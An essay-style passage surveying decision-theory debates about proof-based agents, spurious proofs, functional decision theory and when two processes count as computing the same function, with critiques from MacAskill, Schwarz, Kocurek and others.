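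Slepnev calls this search program malicious, but warns that a badly behaved one could arise by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it returns the payoff of 10. A genuine proof that action 2 is better has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation led to a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might even make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

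One response is that the agent shouldn't have trusted the proof. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* argues that an external proof about someone's behaviour is the reason for that behaviour only if that person defers to such proofs. Slepnev's agent was built to defer to them. But an agent that decides by finding proofs has to act on some of them, so it needs a way to reject spurious ones.

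### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The usual remedy is a rule known as playing chicken with the universe. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. If a system proved that the agent wouldn't take action 2, the agent would take it and the proof would be wrong. So a sound system contains no such proof, which means the agent never has to apply the rule and no spurious proof can be based on such a proof.

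Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which credits the basic idea to Nesov and Slepnev together, applies the rule to an idealised agent. This agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a program will ever stop. To find out whether a statement has a proof, the agent asks whether a search for one would stop, so it doesn't need a limit on the length of proofs. It then follows three steps:

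1. If the formal system proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the system proves that action 1 pays $1,000,000 and that action 2 pays $1,000. If it also proved that action 1 pays $42, it would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, since the payoff can't be both. The agent would then take action 1 because of the first step, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only one payoff for each action, and the agent takes one box. If the system also proves the lemma about `agent2()`, the same argument works for `world2()`.

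With this rule, it no longer matters which proof the agent would have found first. Slepnev had also disliked the earlier agent's limit on proof length, which was arbitrary in that nothing in the world program determines it. With the oracle, the best action is the one that is provably best in the formal system.

No real computer has a halting oracle, but Nesov gives a version of the rule that doesn't need one. Let L be the length of the honest proofs about the two actions. If a spurious proof of similar length gave action 1 a different payoff, the agent could combine it with the honest proof to show that it doesn't take action 1. The combined proof would be slightly longer than 2L. The agent therefore checks all proofs up to that length and does the opposite of whatever they prove about its action. A sound system then has no spurious proofs short enough to interfere. But the designer has to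 know L in advance, and a reader called endoself objected that L might depend on how far the agent checks. Nesov agreed that this was possible and that L would have to be an upper bound that holds however far the agent checks.

The rule protects the agent from spurious proofs that arise from a fast copy, but it doesn't let the agent use the copy. Suppose that `agent2()` is fast and that the agent can prove the lemma within the range it checks. If `agent2()` returns 1, the agent proves that it won't itself return 2, so the rule makes it return 2, which means `agent2()` wasn't a copy. If the system is sound, no program can be fast enough for the agent to run, be provably equivalent to the agent within that range, and also return a definite answer that the agent learns in time.

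The agent may be unable to prove that a fast program matches it, even when it does. In that case, the agent runs the program and treats the result as fixed, as it did with `one()`. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, so the agent returns 2. If `agent2()` is a copy, it also returns 2, and the agent gets $1,000. The same difficulty arises with predictors weaker than the agent.

Nesov responded by extending the rule to other facts. He suggested that an agent may control an event if it can't predict the event outright but can predict it after assuming what its own action will be. A fast `agent2()` fails the first condition because the agent can run it. If the agent avoids learning the output of `agent2()` until it has decided, it might keep the prediction under its control. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov replied that he was not proposing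 a complete decision procedure, and that perhaps the agent should treat all sorts of facts this way.

Some misleading implications don't depend on a proof that the agent won't act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which responds to a conjecture by Garrabrant, describes a world program that pays 5 for action 2 and, for action 1, pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Almost all mathematicians believe it is consistent, so action 1 ought to pay 10. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10.

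Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then there are proofs that action 1 pays 10 and that the agent takes it. Together they prove that the payoff is 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payoff is 0. Since Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning, it proves that action 1 pays 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Yet if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it doesn't prove that the agent won't take action 1.

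### Equivalences that the agent can't prove

Suppose that `agent2()` takes as long to run as the agent does, and that the shortest proof of the lemma is too long for the agent to find. The two programs still return the same number. Slepnev's original agent finds no definite payoff for either action, so it has no basis for choosing. The version with an oracle is instructed to "break down and cry" if an action has no provable payoff. An agent that could also compare the actions case by case would find that action 2 pays $1,000 more whatever `agent2()` returns. It would take both boxes and get $1,000, whereas a longer proof search would have earned it $1,000,000.

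Longer searches can't completely solve the problem, because program equivalence is undecidable and any sound formal system fails to prove some true equivalences between programs that take inputs.

Whether a process counts therefore depends on how its code is written as well as on what it returns. A commenter on Slepnev's post worried that an agent with finite resources may be able to prove things about one program that it can't prove about another with the same output. Nesov replied that the definition of a value matters and the value itself doesn't. So two agents with the same output but different search limits can have different amounts of control over the same world. A predictor could also scramble her copy's code until the lemma was too hard to prove, which would remove the copy from the agent's control without changing any of her forecasts.

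Code substitution had a similar weakness, since it failed when a copy was translated into another programming language. The provability view is a large improvement because ordinary translations no longer matter. But what counts as the agent's decision still depends on how good the agent is at proving theorems, which seems irrelevant.

One defense of this view is that a decision theory is supposed to guide choices, and an agent can't be guided by a connection it can't find. This is a good reason to use provable connections in deliberation, but a weaker reason to deny that other connections exist. If the agent finds the lemma after a week of searching, it learns that `agent2()` matches its output, but the two already matched before it found the proof. Provability seems to describe which copies an agent can take into account, but why they are copies needs another explanation.

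There is no general method for finding an agent's equivalent copies in its environment. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one comment explains that the world program the agent receives isn't divided into the agent and everything else. Another describes the missing method as a way to "factor" one program by another, which would amount to finding everything in the world that correlates with the agent.

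The problem was still open in October 2025, when a comment on LessWrong noted that there was no satisfactory general account of how one program's behaviour influences another's when neither contains the other. One could say that the first program controls the second, or that the second analyses the first. The comment added that people affect the world partly through how others reason about what they might do, and that looking for the agent as a component of the world would miss this.

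## The view that every implementation of the same function counts

Under functional decision theory (FDT), `agent2()` is a copy of `agent()` because both programs compute the same function, whether or not the agent can prove that they do. When an FDT agent supposes that one of them returns a different output, it supposes that the other does too. The programming language, the hardware and the length of the shortest proof that the two programs agree don't matter.

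Yudkowsky and Soares open with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms who know that they reason the same way. An FDT agent treats its current reasoning as happening in both rooms. If that reasoning leads to cooperation, both players cooperate and the agent gets $1,000,000, but if it leads to defection, the agent gets $1,000. The agent therefore cooperates, without believing that its choice has any causal effect on its twin.

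Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, draw the general conclusion that the same decision procedure can run in many places, not just in one mind, and that a rational agent should take every instance into account.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function if both systems compute it. Their example is two calculators of different designs, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display can infer what the other shows.

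Calculators on Earth might agree because of a common cause, since they all share some history. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The displays still agree, although the calculators have no engineer in common, because both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions really exist as objects. They describe both calculators as depending on a function, and not on each other, only because this is simpler to explain.

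Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. Properties that match by coincidence do not depend on each other. For example, her calculator and another in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

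The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished types from tokens. The word "banana", for example, contains one type of vowel, the letter *a*, and three tokens of it. In these terms, a CDT agent imagines changing one token, its own action here and now, while an FDT agent imagines changing the type, and so every token.

Newcomb's predictor fits this view less well than a second calculator does, because she only represents the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares describe her representation as a twin of the agent inside her mind. Her mistakes weaken the dependence of her prediction on that function but don't remove it. Similarly, a cosmic ray might corrupt one of two calculators doing the same calculation, but seeing 7336 on one display is still good evidence that the other shows 7336.

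Levinstein and Soares extend the view to a predictor who has no model of the agent. In their example, Death has already chosen whether to wait in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow by looking up the agent in an appointment book that reliably lists where people will be. The agent values its life at $1,000 and dies if it is in the same city as Death. For $1, it can buy a truly random coin and use it to pick a city. The book may show that the agent will randomise, but not how the coin will land.

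An FDT agent reasons that the book lists "Damascus" because its own decision procedure outputs "stay". It expects to meet Death wherever it goes and get nothing unless it buys the coin, which gives it an even chance of survival and an expected payoff of 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. It therefore buys the coin. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed. The probabilities it assigns to the two cities add up to 1, so it expects at least $500 from going to the city where Death is less likely to be, and the coin seems to be a waste of money.

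The verdict on the coin is attractive, but an appointment book doesn't compute anything, so Levinstein and Soares count more cases than the definition of subjunctive dependence covers. They require only that the prediction depend somehow on the function's output. But they don't accept every reliable sign of what the agent will do. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed FDT agent also takes both boxes, because no decision would have changed its eye colour. Neal suspects that FDT also recommends taking both boxes when the predictor merely sorts people into categories.

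FDT differs from EDT in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't evaluate anyone's decision and would be there whatever the decision function returned.

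### The rule

To state FDT formally, Yudkowsky and Soares use the same kind of diagram that makes CDT precise, a graph of variables joined by arrows, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. The operation do(X = v) sets the variable X to the value v and updates only what the arrows lead to from there. Where V is the payoff and E is its expected value, the two theories choose the action *a* that maximises:

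- CDT: E(V | do(Act = *a*))
- FDT: E(V | do(F = *a*))

"Act" stands for what the agent's body does, and F stands for the output of the agent's decision function on its current inputs. Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

One of the function's inputs is the graph itself, so the graph has to contain a variable whose name refers to the whole graph. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this circularity is harmless. The agent needs a name for the output but doesn't need to know its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain descriptions of themselves.

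In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to the action and from F to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box and the action together determine the payoff. A separate variable makes the prediction match F with probability 0.99. The agent performs the operation once for each output:

| | do(F = 1) | do(F = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Take one box | Take both boxes |
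| Probability that the opaque box is full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Expected payoff | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent could use the same graph but would set the action. No arrow runs from the action to the prediction, so taking both boxes would again pay $1,000 more.

An FDT agent that understands this calculation can be almost certain that it will take one box, and therefore about 99% certain that the million is there. It still won't switch to taking both, because to evaluate that option it has to set F to 2, and under that supposition the box is probably empty. This reasoning is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts the arrow from F to the prediction.

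### Where the arrows come from

If we delete that arrow, the FDT agent takes both boxes. FDT's formal rule gives no reason to keep or delete the arrow, because the graph is an input to the rule. Whoever draws the graph therefore decides which processes count as occurrences of the agent's decision, much as the author of a world program does by choosing where to write `agent()`.

Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They also considered an operation that would make any chosen logical sentence true and update all other beliefs to fit, but it isn't clear how to define one, so they assume the graph of subjunctive dependence instead.

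*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares what the two theories need to know. A CDT agent could in principle learn from a trial that randomly assigns actions to similar agents in the same situation and records their payoffs, but nobody can randomly assign outputs to a mathematical function. We can imagine a world in which some source code compiles differently everywhere, but we don't know what observations would reveal what the rest of that world is like. Levinstein and Soares hope that an agent can infer some of the arrows from its conditional probabilities. Those probabilities can't be enough on their own, since a predictor who looks at eye colour may be just as accurate as one who models the agent.

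A further theory is needed to account for copies that match only approximately. Levinstein and Soares want the agent's output and the predictor's to vary together even if the predictor runs an imperfect approximation of the agent, and they concede that this requires an account of similarity between algorithms, which doesn't exist yet. A comment on the LessWrong post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says that without such an account, even if someone worked out how to reason about impossible outputs, FDT would be only "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates with exact copies of its own source code and with nobody else. It would then be no better than code substitution at recognising a translated copy.

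MacDermott and colleagues also show that Newcomb's problem is a poor test of whether every implementation counts. They separate two features of FDT. An FDT agent chooses a rule for deciding, without first taking its observations into account, which they call being updateless. It also supposes that the rule changes wherever it occurs. An updateless version of CDT has the first feature but not the second:

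| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's decision rule helps cause the forecast. If the rule had been different, the predictor would have found that rule instead. The twin, however, has not examined the agent. In this version of the twin case, both players have the same source code, and changing how it compiles on one machine changes only the player on that machine. An agent will expect the other player to change too only if it imagines the code compiling differently everywhere.

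Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in both cases and needs only correlations. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, since the two seem to differ only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined. This is a practical reason to do without subjunctive dependence, but it doesn't explain which processes are copies, because an EDT agent doesn't distinguish a copy from any other good evidence.

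### Supposing that a function has another output

Even with a complete graph, an FDT agent that takes one box has to evaluate do(F = 2), which is a counterpossible because F is a fixed function with fixed inputs.

The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows that supposing a function has a different output can mean several things. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Taken literally, this implies that no number equals itself, since subtracting 1048 from both sides gives that 6288 is not 6288, and similar steps work for other numbers. But it could also mean that addition has a single exception, for this pair of numbers, or that the numeral "1048" stands for some other number. Similarly, an agent's function might return something else in this one problem, or it might be a different procedure that also decides many other problems differently. If the predictor bases her prediction on the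 agent's behaviour elsewhere, the payoff depends on which of these the agent supposes.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, as a way around the impossibility. Its agent asks what would happen if it used another function, rather than what would happen if its own function had another output. Its actual function, *d*, goes through a list of alternatives that doesn't include *d*, works out how well the agent would do with each, and copies the best one. These hypotheticals are possible because an agent could run some function *f* instead of *d*.

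In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has modelled *d*. If the agent imagines only itself running *f*, the predictor's forecast doesn't change, and taking both boxes again seems to pay $1,000 more. To avoid this, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* makes the predictions that would be right if *d* behaved like *f*. But *d* doesn't behave like *f*, so the agent is again supposing something impossible. Code substitution fails in `world2()` for the same reason.

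Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about a statement such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" without knowing whether it is a contradiction. An FDT agent also doesn't need a general theory, only answers to questions like "how would this prediction change if my function had a different output?", which people handle fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may be nearly certain of its output and still has to suppose a different one.

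### When the agent knows its own function

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Kocurek argues that the problem arises less often than both sides assume. Kocurek favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. The argument rests on an ambiguity in the phrase "my decision algorithm". The phrase "the number of planets" is ambiguous in the same way. There are eight planets and there could have been seven, but the number eight could not have been seven. If "my decision algorithm" names one particular function (the *de re* reading), that function could not have had a different output. If it means "whatever algorithm I use" (the *de dicto* reading), we can suppose a different output in the ordinary way, because the agent might have used a different algorithm.

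The *de dicto* reading still favours taking one box, because if the agent's algorithm, whatever it was, had output two-boxing, the predictor would very likely have foreseen it. Kocurek adds that this is the natural reading for people, who hardly ever know which function describes their own decision-making. The two readings give the same result only if the agent is certain that it would be using the same function even if the output were different, a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. A person might meet this condition after years of therapy or brain scans. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might meet it easily, and FDT was developed with such agents in mind.

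This looks like FDT′ again, but the timing differs. Under the *de dicto* reading, the agent would already have had the other algorithm when the predictor examined it, so ordinary causes would change her forecast. The same reasoning applies to every copy that somebody made by studying the agent.

Kocurek's argument doesn't work for the calculators on different sides of the universe. Suppose that an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an alien who arrived at the same decision function independently. If the agent had used another algorithm, the alien would still have used the original one. The alien's move is therefore fixed under the *de dicto* reading, and the agent should defect. An FDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, cooperates. Kocurek's argument preserves FDT's verdict about predictors, but someone who wants every implementation to count, including unrelated ones, still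 needs the counterpossible.

Kocurek thinks counterpossibles are manageable too. Some philosophers evaluate them by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, and others by adding mathematical facts to causal graphs, treated as variables. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worried that impossible suppositions would break the laws of probability. If an agent supposes both A and not-A, each should have a probability of 1, yet the two probabilities must add to 1. Kocurek replies that the word "not" in the agent's supposition needn't mean what it means in the theorist's statement of those laws. The agent is trying out another interpretation of its own terms, and the theorist can describe this with ordinary, consistent probabilities.

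Which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and Kocurek offers no general way to choose among them. The agent's decision in `world2()` depends on which one is used. The agent takes one box if the reinterpretation changes the outputs of `agent()` and `agent2()` together, but takes both boxes if it changes only the output of `agent()`.

### Definitions that vary the source code

Dependence can also be defined without mentioning functions. Under one such definition, a predictor depends on the agent to the extent that her forecasts rest on correlations that hold whatever source code the agent has. A predictor who relies on eye colour fails this test, because a designer could write code that takes both boxes whatever the agent's eye colour. A predictor who reads the code passes, because her forecast changes with the code.

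The case of a predictor who knows the agent's record but not its function motivated this definition. Suppose she has watched 100 earlier games and predicts one-boxing if the agent took one box in more than half of them. She seems to fall outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because she doesn't compute the agent's function. Critics replied that their definition does cover her, because the earlier choices were outputs of the same function. The agent gets $1,000,000 if that function returns 1 in every game, since her record then shows 100 cases of one-boxing, and $1,000 if it always returns 2.

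An agent that knows her method can do even better by taking one box in slightly more than half of the games. The opaque box is then always full, and the average payoff approaches 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,500. But the agent must treat different games differently, so its function needs the history of play or something similar as an input. Its earlier choices are then the function's outputs for other inputs, so it is less clear that they depend on today's decision.

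Under the definition by source code, whether a differently implemented copy counts can depend, awkwardly, on when the designer chooses the code. Suppose the predictor translated `agent()` into another language to make `agent2()`. If the designer chooses the code before the translation, a change in the code changes both programs, so `agent2()` counts. If the designer chooses it afterwards, a change destroys the match, so `agent2()` doesn't count. An alien that implements the same function never counts.

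A similar approach recasts FDT as a search over programs. It treats the environment as a program that takes the agent's policy as input. The search tries every policy in that program and picks the one with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the environment runs the policy once for the prediction and once for the choice. Each policy is a separate program with its own output, so the search doesn't need to suppose anything impossible.

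On this reading, CDT and FDT disagree about what an agent can do to its environment. A CDT agent evaluates actions as if it could override its own policy after the forecast, the way a cosmic ray might by flipping a bit in its hardware. An agent that the predictor expected to take one box could then take both and leave with $1,001,000. But it can't get this payoff if its only influence is through its policy and the predictor has already run that policy.

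When the predictor runs a translation, though, her computer contains `agent2()`. The search leaves `agent2()` unchanged, so taking both boxes again pays $1,000 more. To get FDT's answer, the programmer has to put the candidate policy in the prediction line, on the grounds that `agent2()` computes the same function as the agent.

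## Whether there is a fact about two processes computing the same function

We can easily tell whether `agent()` and `agent2()` agree, because both return a number. A physical predictor is harder to compare with an agent, because someone has to decide which voltage changes in her computer, or which neural firings in her brain, stand for 1 and which stand for 2. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that no fact about the world determines which interpretation is correct. If so, there is often no fact about whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and in those cases FDT gives no definite advice.

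### The foreign calculator

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, ours shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. For 3 − 5, ours shows −2 and the foreign one shows 2.

If the minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and reports its negative, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, it runs the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks that we have two physical processes and a choice of how to interpret them, with no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator "really" runs.

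Asking the manufacturer doesn't help much. If the foreigners changed their notation tomorrow, nothing inside the calculator would change, so it would be odd if the calculator started running a different algorithm.

The same ambiguity can affect a predictor who simulates the agent. Suppose her machine displays 2 when the simulated agent takes one box and 1 when it takes both. If we read the display literally, the machine computes a different function from the agent's, so an FDT agent treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. If we instead read 2 as "one box" and 1 as "both boxes", the machine computes the agent's function, so the agent compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,000 for both and takes one. MacAskill concludes that FDT's recommendation depends on which reading we choose, and that the choice is arbitrary.

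Whether the agent and the predictor's machine compute the same function is less arbitrary than it is for the calculators, because the predictor acts on what she sees. If she knows that her machine swaps the labels, she fills the opaque box when the machine displays 2, and the box is full exactly when the agent takes only that box. The payoffs depend on how she responds to the display, so the agent can ignore what the symbols mean.

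An FDT agent has to know that the process behind the forecast computes the agent's own function, which requires some way of telling what that process computes. A match between the box's contents and the agent's choice isn't enough, because a predictor who relies on eye colour might achieve the same match, and FDT is supposed to ignore such a predictor.

### Part of the US economy

According to MacAskill, the best response would be a convincing theory of when a physical process carries out a given computation. Philosophers have proposed several theories, most of which require a mapping from the states of the process to the states of the computation. Because there can be many such mappings, these theories imply that very many processes carry out very many computations at once.

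A theory that requires only some mapping between states would count a traffic light as running `agent()`. Suppose a run of `agent()` has four stages: it reads the world program, works out the payoff for action 1, works out the payoff for action 2, and returns 1. A British traffic light also has four stages: red, red and amber, green, and amber. If we pair the stages in order, the light goes through the agent's whole deliberation every minute or so.

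In a larger example from MacAskill, the physical process underlying some part of the US economy happens to have the same structure as the FDT agent's algorithm. When the agent supposes that its function returns something else, it must also suppose that the economy is different. For instance, the economy might be in recession if the function returns 1. An agent that cares about other people would have to weigh the recession against the million dollars, even though the recession has nothing to do with which boxes it takes.

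One response, from the philosopher David Chalmers, is to require that the mapping match parts of the process to parts of the computation, and that those parts change as the computation specifies from every state, including states that never occur. The traffic light fails this test because it would show the same colours even if the payoffs in the world program were reversed.

Chalmers's account came up in the comments on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. A commenter argued that the economy would count as running a person's algorithm only if it contained something close to a full simulation of a human brain. In that case, the commenter would accept that the person's decisions had some influence on the economy. Bentham's Bulldog replied that even if something in the economy corresponded to defecting, defecting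 wouldn't seem to make any difference to it.

The stricter test makes accidental copies of people very unlikely, but it is less effective for simple agents. If an agent only compares two numbers and picks the action with the larger one, every shop that compares two suppliers' prices does much the same. A defender of FDT can reply that the shops compare different numbers and so never receive the agent's inputs. But that reply requires a rule for when two inputs are the same, which raises MacAskill's question again.

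### The objection in 2026

Bentham's Bulldog repeats both of MacAskill's examples and adds an objection that would remain even if we could always tell when two algorithms were the same. A predictor usually runs an algorithm similar to the agent's, hardly ever exactly the same one. Applying FDT therefore requires an account of how her algorithm would change if the agent's had a different output. Bentham's Bulldog asks the same question about a person and their brother, or about Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two successive versions of an AI model. It is hard to see what would determine how one impossible change affects another.

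An agent could instead ask what it would expect the predictor's algorithm to return if it learned its own algorithm's output. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, if the agent learned that its algorithm recommended smoking, it would expect to have the lesion, so it would decide not to smoke.

Suppose the agent applies this reasoning only to other algorithms and treats everything else as fixed. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so the agent smokes. But Bentham's Bulldog changes the case so that the lesion itself does no harm. Instead, an algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if so, damages the agent's health and makes the agent more likely to smoke. Smoking is now evidence of what the algorithm returned, so the agent again gives up a harmless pleasure.

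A defender of FDT would say that the checking algorithm doesn't compute the agent's decision function and so shouldn't count. This seems right, but it relies on a standard for which algorithms are similar enough to the agent's. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the standard can't be how well their outputs correlate, since FDT is meant to ignore mere correlation. It also can't include irrelevant similarities, such as whether two people make the same jokes.

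A further puzzle concerns a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to the agent until the game began. The other player has defected, but the agent doesn't base its decision on this. Bentham's Bulldog asks what the agent has most reason to do:

| The agent's action | What this seems to imply | What FDT then recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The players run the same algorithm | Cooperate, since 2 for both cooperating is more than 1 for both defecting |
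| Cooperate | The players run different algorithms | Defect, since 1 is more than 0 against a player who defects anyway |

Whatever the agent does, FDT seems to recommend the opposite. The puzzle depends on using the agent's action in this one game to decide whether the players share an algorithm. If both are deterministic and have the same internal state and inputs, they must act alike, so the second row is impossible and the agent defects. Under FDT, it should have cooperated. If some difference between them can make them act differently, they didn't share an algorithm for this game, and the agent should defect. FDT therefore gives one answer in each case, although the agent may not know which case it is in. A definition based only on the players' past behaviour would not distinguish the cases.

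Bentham's Bulldog concludes that without answers to these questions, FDT is "a collection of suggestions" and not a theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply that defends FDT's verdicts, leaves this objection to people who know more about research on logical counterfactuals. A commenter on the original post asked whether FDT's supporters had ever been unable to give the FDT answer to a decision problem. The supporters' agreement on the standard cases is some evidence that they share a method. But they learned many of those cases along with the accepted answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence about new cases.

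### Schwarz's complaint

Before these exchanges, Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published the main criticisms from a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. An FDT agent has to suppose that a function returned a different output, and then work out how probable each outcome would be. Schwarz complained that the paper doesn't explain how to work out these probabilities. One of his worries was whether the resulting numbers would still obey the laws of probability, a question Kocurek later tried to answer. Two others were about what else would change if the function's output were different.

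Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime number by supposing that there is one and accepting whatever follows, however absurd. By that standard, if FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and, as Schwarz adds, a round square.

The other worry is that supposing a function gives a different output for one problem may also mean supposing different outputs for others, because a function isn't an event with a time and place. The agent might then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because a function that did so would also make a profitable choice in another problem.

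In Schwarz's case Procreation, the supposition extends to a choice made before the agent was born. Someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make their life miserable. They believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably never have been born, and they would rather live miserably than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children.

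One defence of FDT puts numbers on this. A happy life without children is worth $1,000,000, a miserable life with them is worth $100,000, and not existing is worth nothing. If the father's choice matches the agent's 99% of the time, the expected values are:

- Having children: 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000
- Not having children: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

A CDT agent treats its own existence as settled, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and has no children. Heighn, who defends FDT in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, considers this an unfair comparison of FDT and CDT because the father follows FDT whichever theory the agent follows. In Heighn's version, the father follows the same theory as the agent, so of the two, only FDT agents exist and have children.

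Both versions assume that the father counts as a copy of the agent if he follows the same theory. But the father had different memories, lived at a different time, and thought about a different father. He and the agent compute the same function on the same input only if we translate between their circumstances, so that "my father" in the agent's reasoning corresponds to "my father" in the father's reasoning. If we reject that translation, the father's choice is fixed and an FDT agent has no children.

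Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This could be true or false in the ordinary way, and it resembles the *de dicto* reading that Kocurek later defended. It also makes Procreation less strange, since supposing that I am a different kind of agent gives no obvious reason to suppose that my father was too. But like the *de dicto* reading, it does not extend to copies that arose independently.

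In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) doubts that FDT's own supposition can be repaired. For example, one might suppose that a computer program returns 2 when it in fact returns 1. Peano arithmetic can prove the program's actual output, so adding this supposition to it produces a contradiction. jessicata thinks the difficulty is philosophical as well as technical, and that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist.

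Kocurek is more optimistic and suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs or rankings of impossible worlds earn them the most across a range of typical cases. An agent could learn this even if there is no fact about which graph is correct, but its training would have to include cases where differently implemented copies affect what it earns.

### A shared subfunction

One answer to MacAskill is that the calculators depend on the same thing even if they compute different functions. Heighn first points out that FDT is about functions, so it doesn't matter whether two processes use the same algorithm. A calculator's properties also can't depend on how people read it, since people may read it differently. Heighn therefore takes the displays literally. Our calculator turns "2 + 2" into "4" and the foreign one turns it into "−4", so they compute different functions.

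But the foreign calculator has to find the ordinary answer before it can add a minus sign. Ordinary addition is therefore a subfunction, meaning a function the calculator computes on the way to its output. If 2 + 2 were 5, our calculator would show 5 and the foreign one would show −5. A predictor's machine that displays 2 to mean one box could depend on the agent's function in the same way.

This is a good answer if we know how the foreign calculator works. But MacAskill describes only what it displays, and it might negate 6288 and 1048 before adding them, without ever computing the ordinary sum. Another participant in the discussion asked why we shouldn't say that our calculator depends on the foreign one's function, since we could equally describe ours as finding −4 and dropping the minus sign. Any calculation can be described as computing a different function and then converting the result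 back.

One reply was that the direction doesn't matter, because FDT requires only that the two outputs be correlated. Each output determines the other in every possible world where both calculators work properly. This removes the need to look for a subfunction inside either calculator, and it changes the standard to whether each output can be recovered from the other by a fixed translation.

### Relabelling

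Pragmatic FDT, which a decision theorist proposed in 2026, makes that translation its definition of equivalence. A relabelling pairs the inputs of one process with the inputs of another, and does the same for their outputs, in a way that can be reversed. If *f* is the agent's function, *g* is the other process's function and φ is the relabelling, the two are equivalent when

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹.

Reading from right to left, we take an input to the other process, translate it into the agent's terms, apply the agent's function, and translate the result back. If this always gives the other process's output, the relabelling holds.

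For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and adds a minus sign to outputs that lack one and removes it from outputs that have one. With 6288 + 1048, our calculator gives 7336, φ turns this into −7336, and the foreign calculator shows −7336. With 3 − 5, the three steps give −2, 2 and 2. The relabelling also works for zero if φ applies to the symbols on the display, because the foreign calculator shows "−0". It holds whatever the minus sign means in the foreign country, so the agent doesn't need to settle the question that MacAskill considers unanswerable.

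A relabelling may cover only some inputs. For example, one calculator may have a key with no counterpart on the other. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent needs to know only that both players will cooperate or both will defect.

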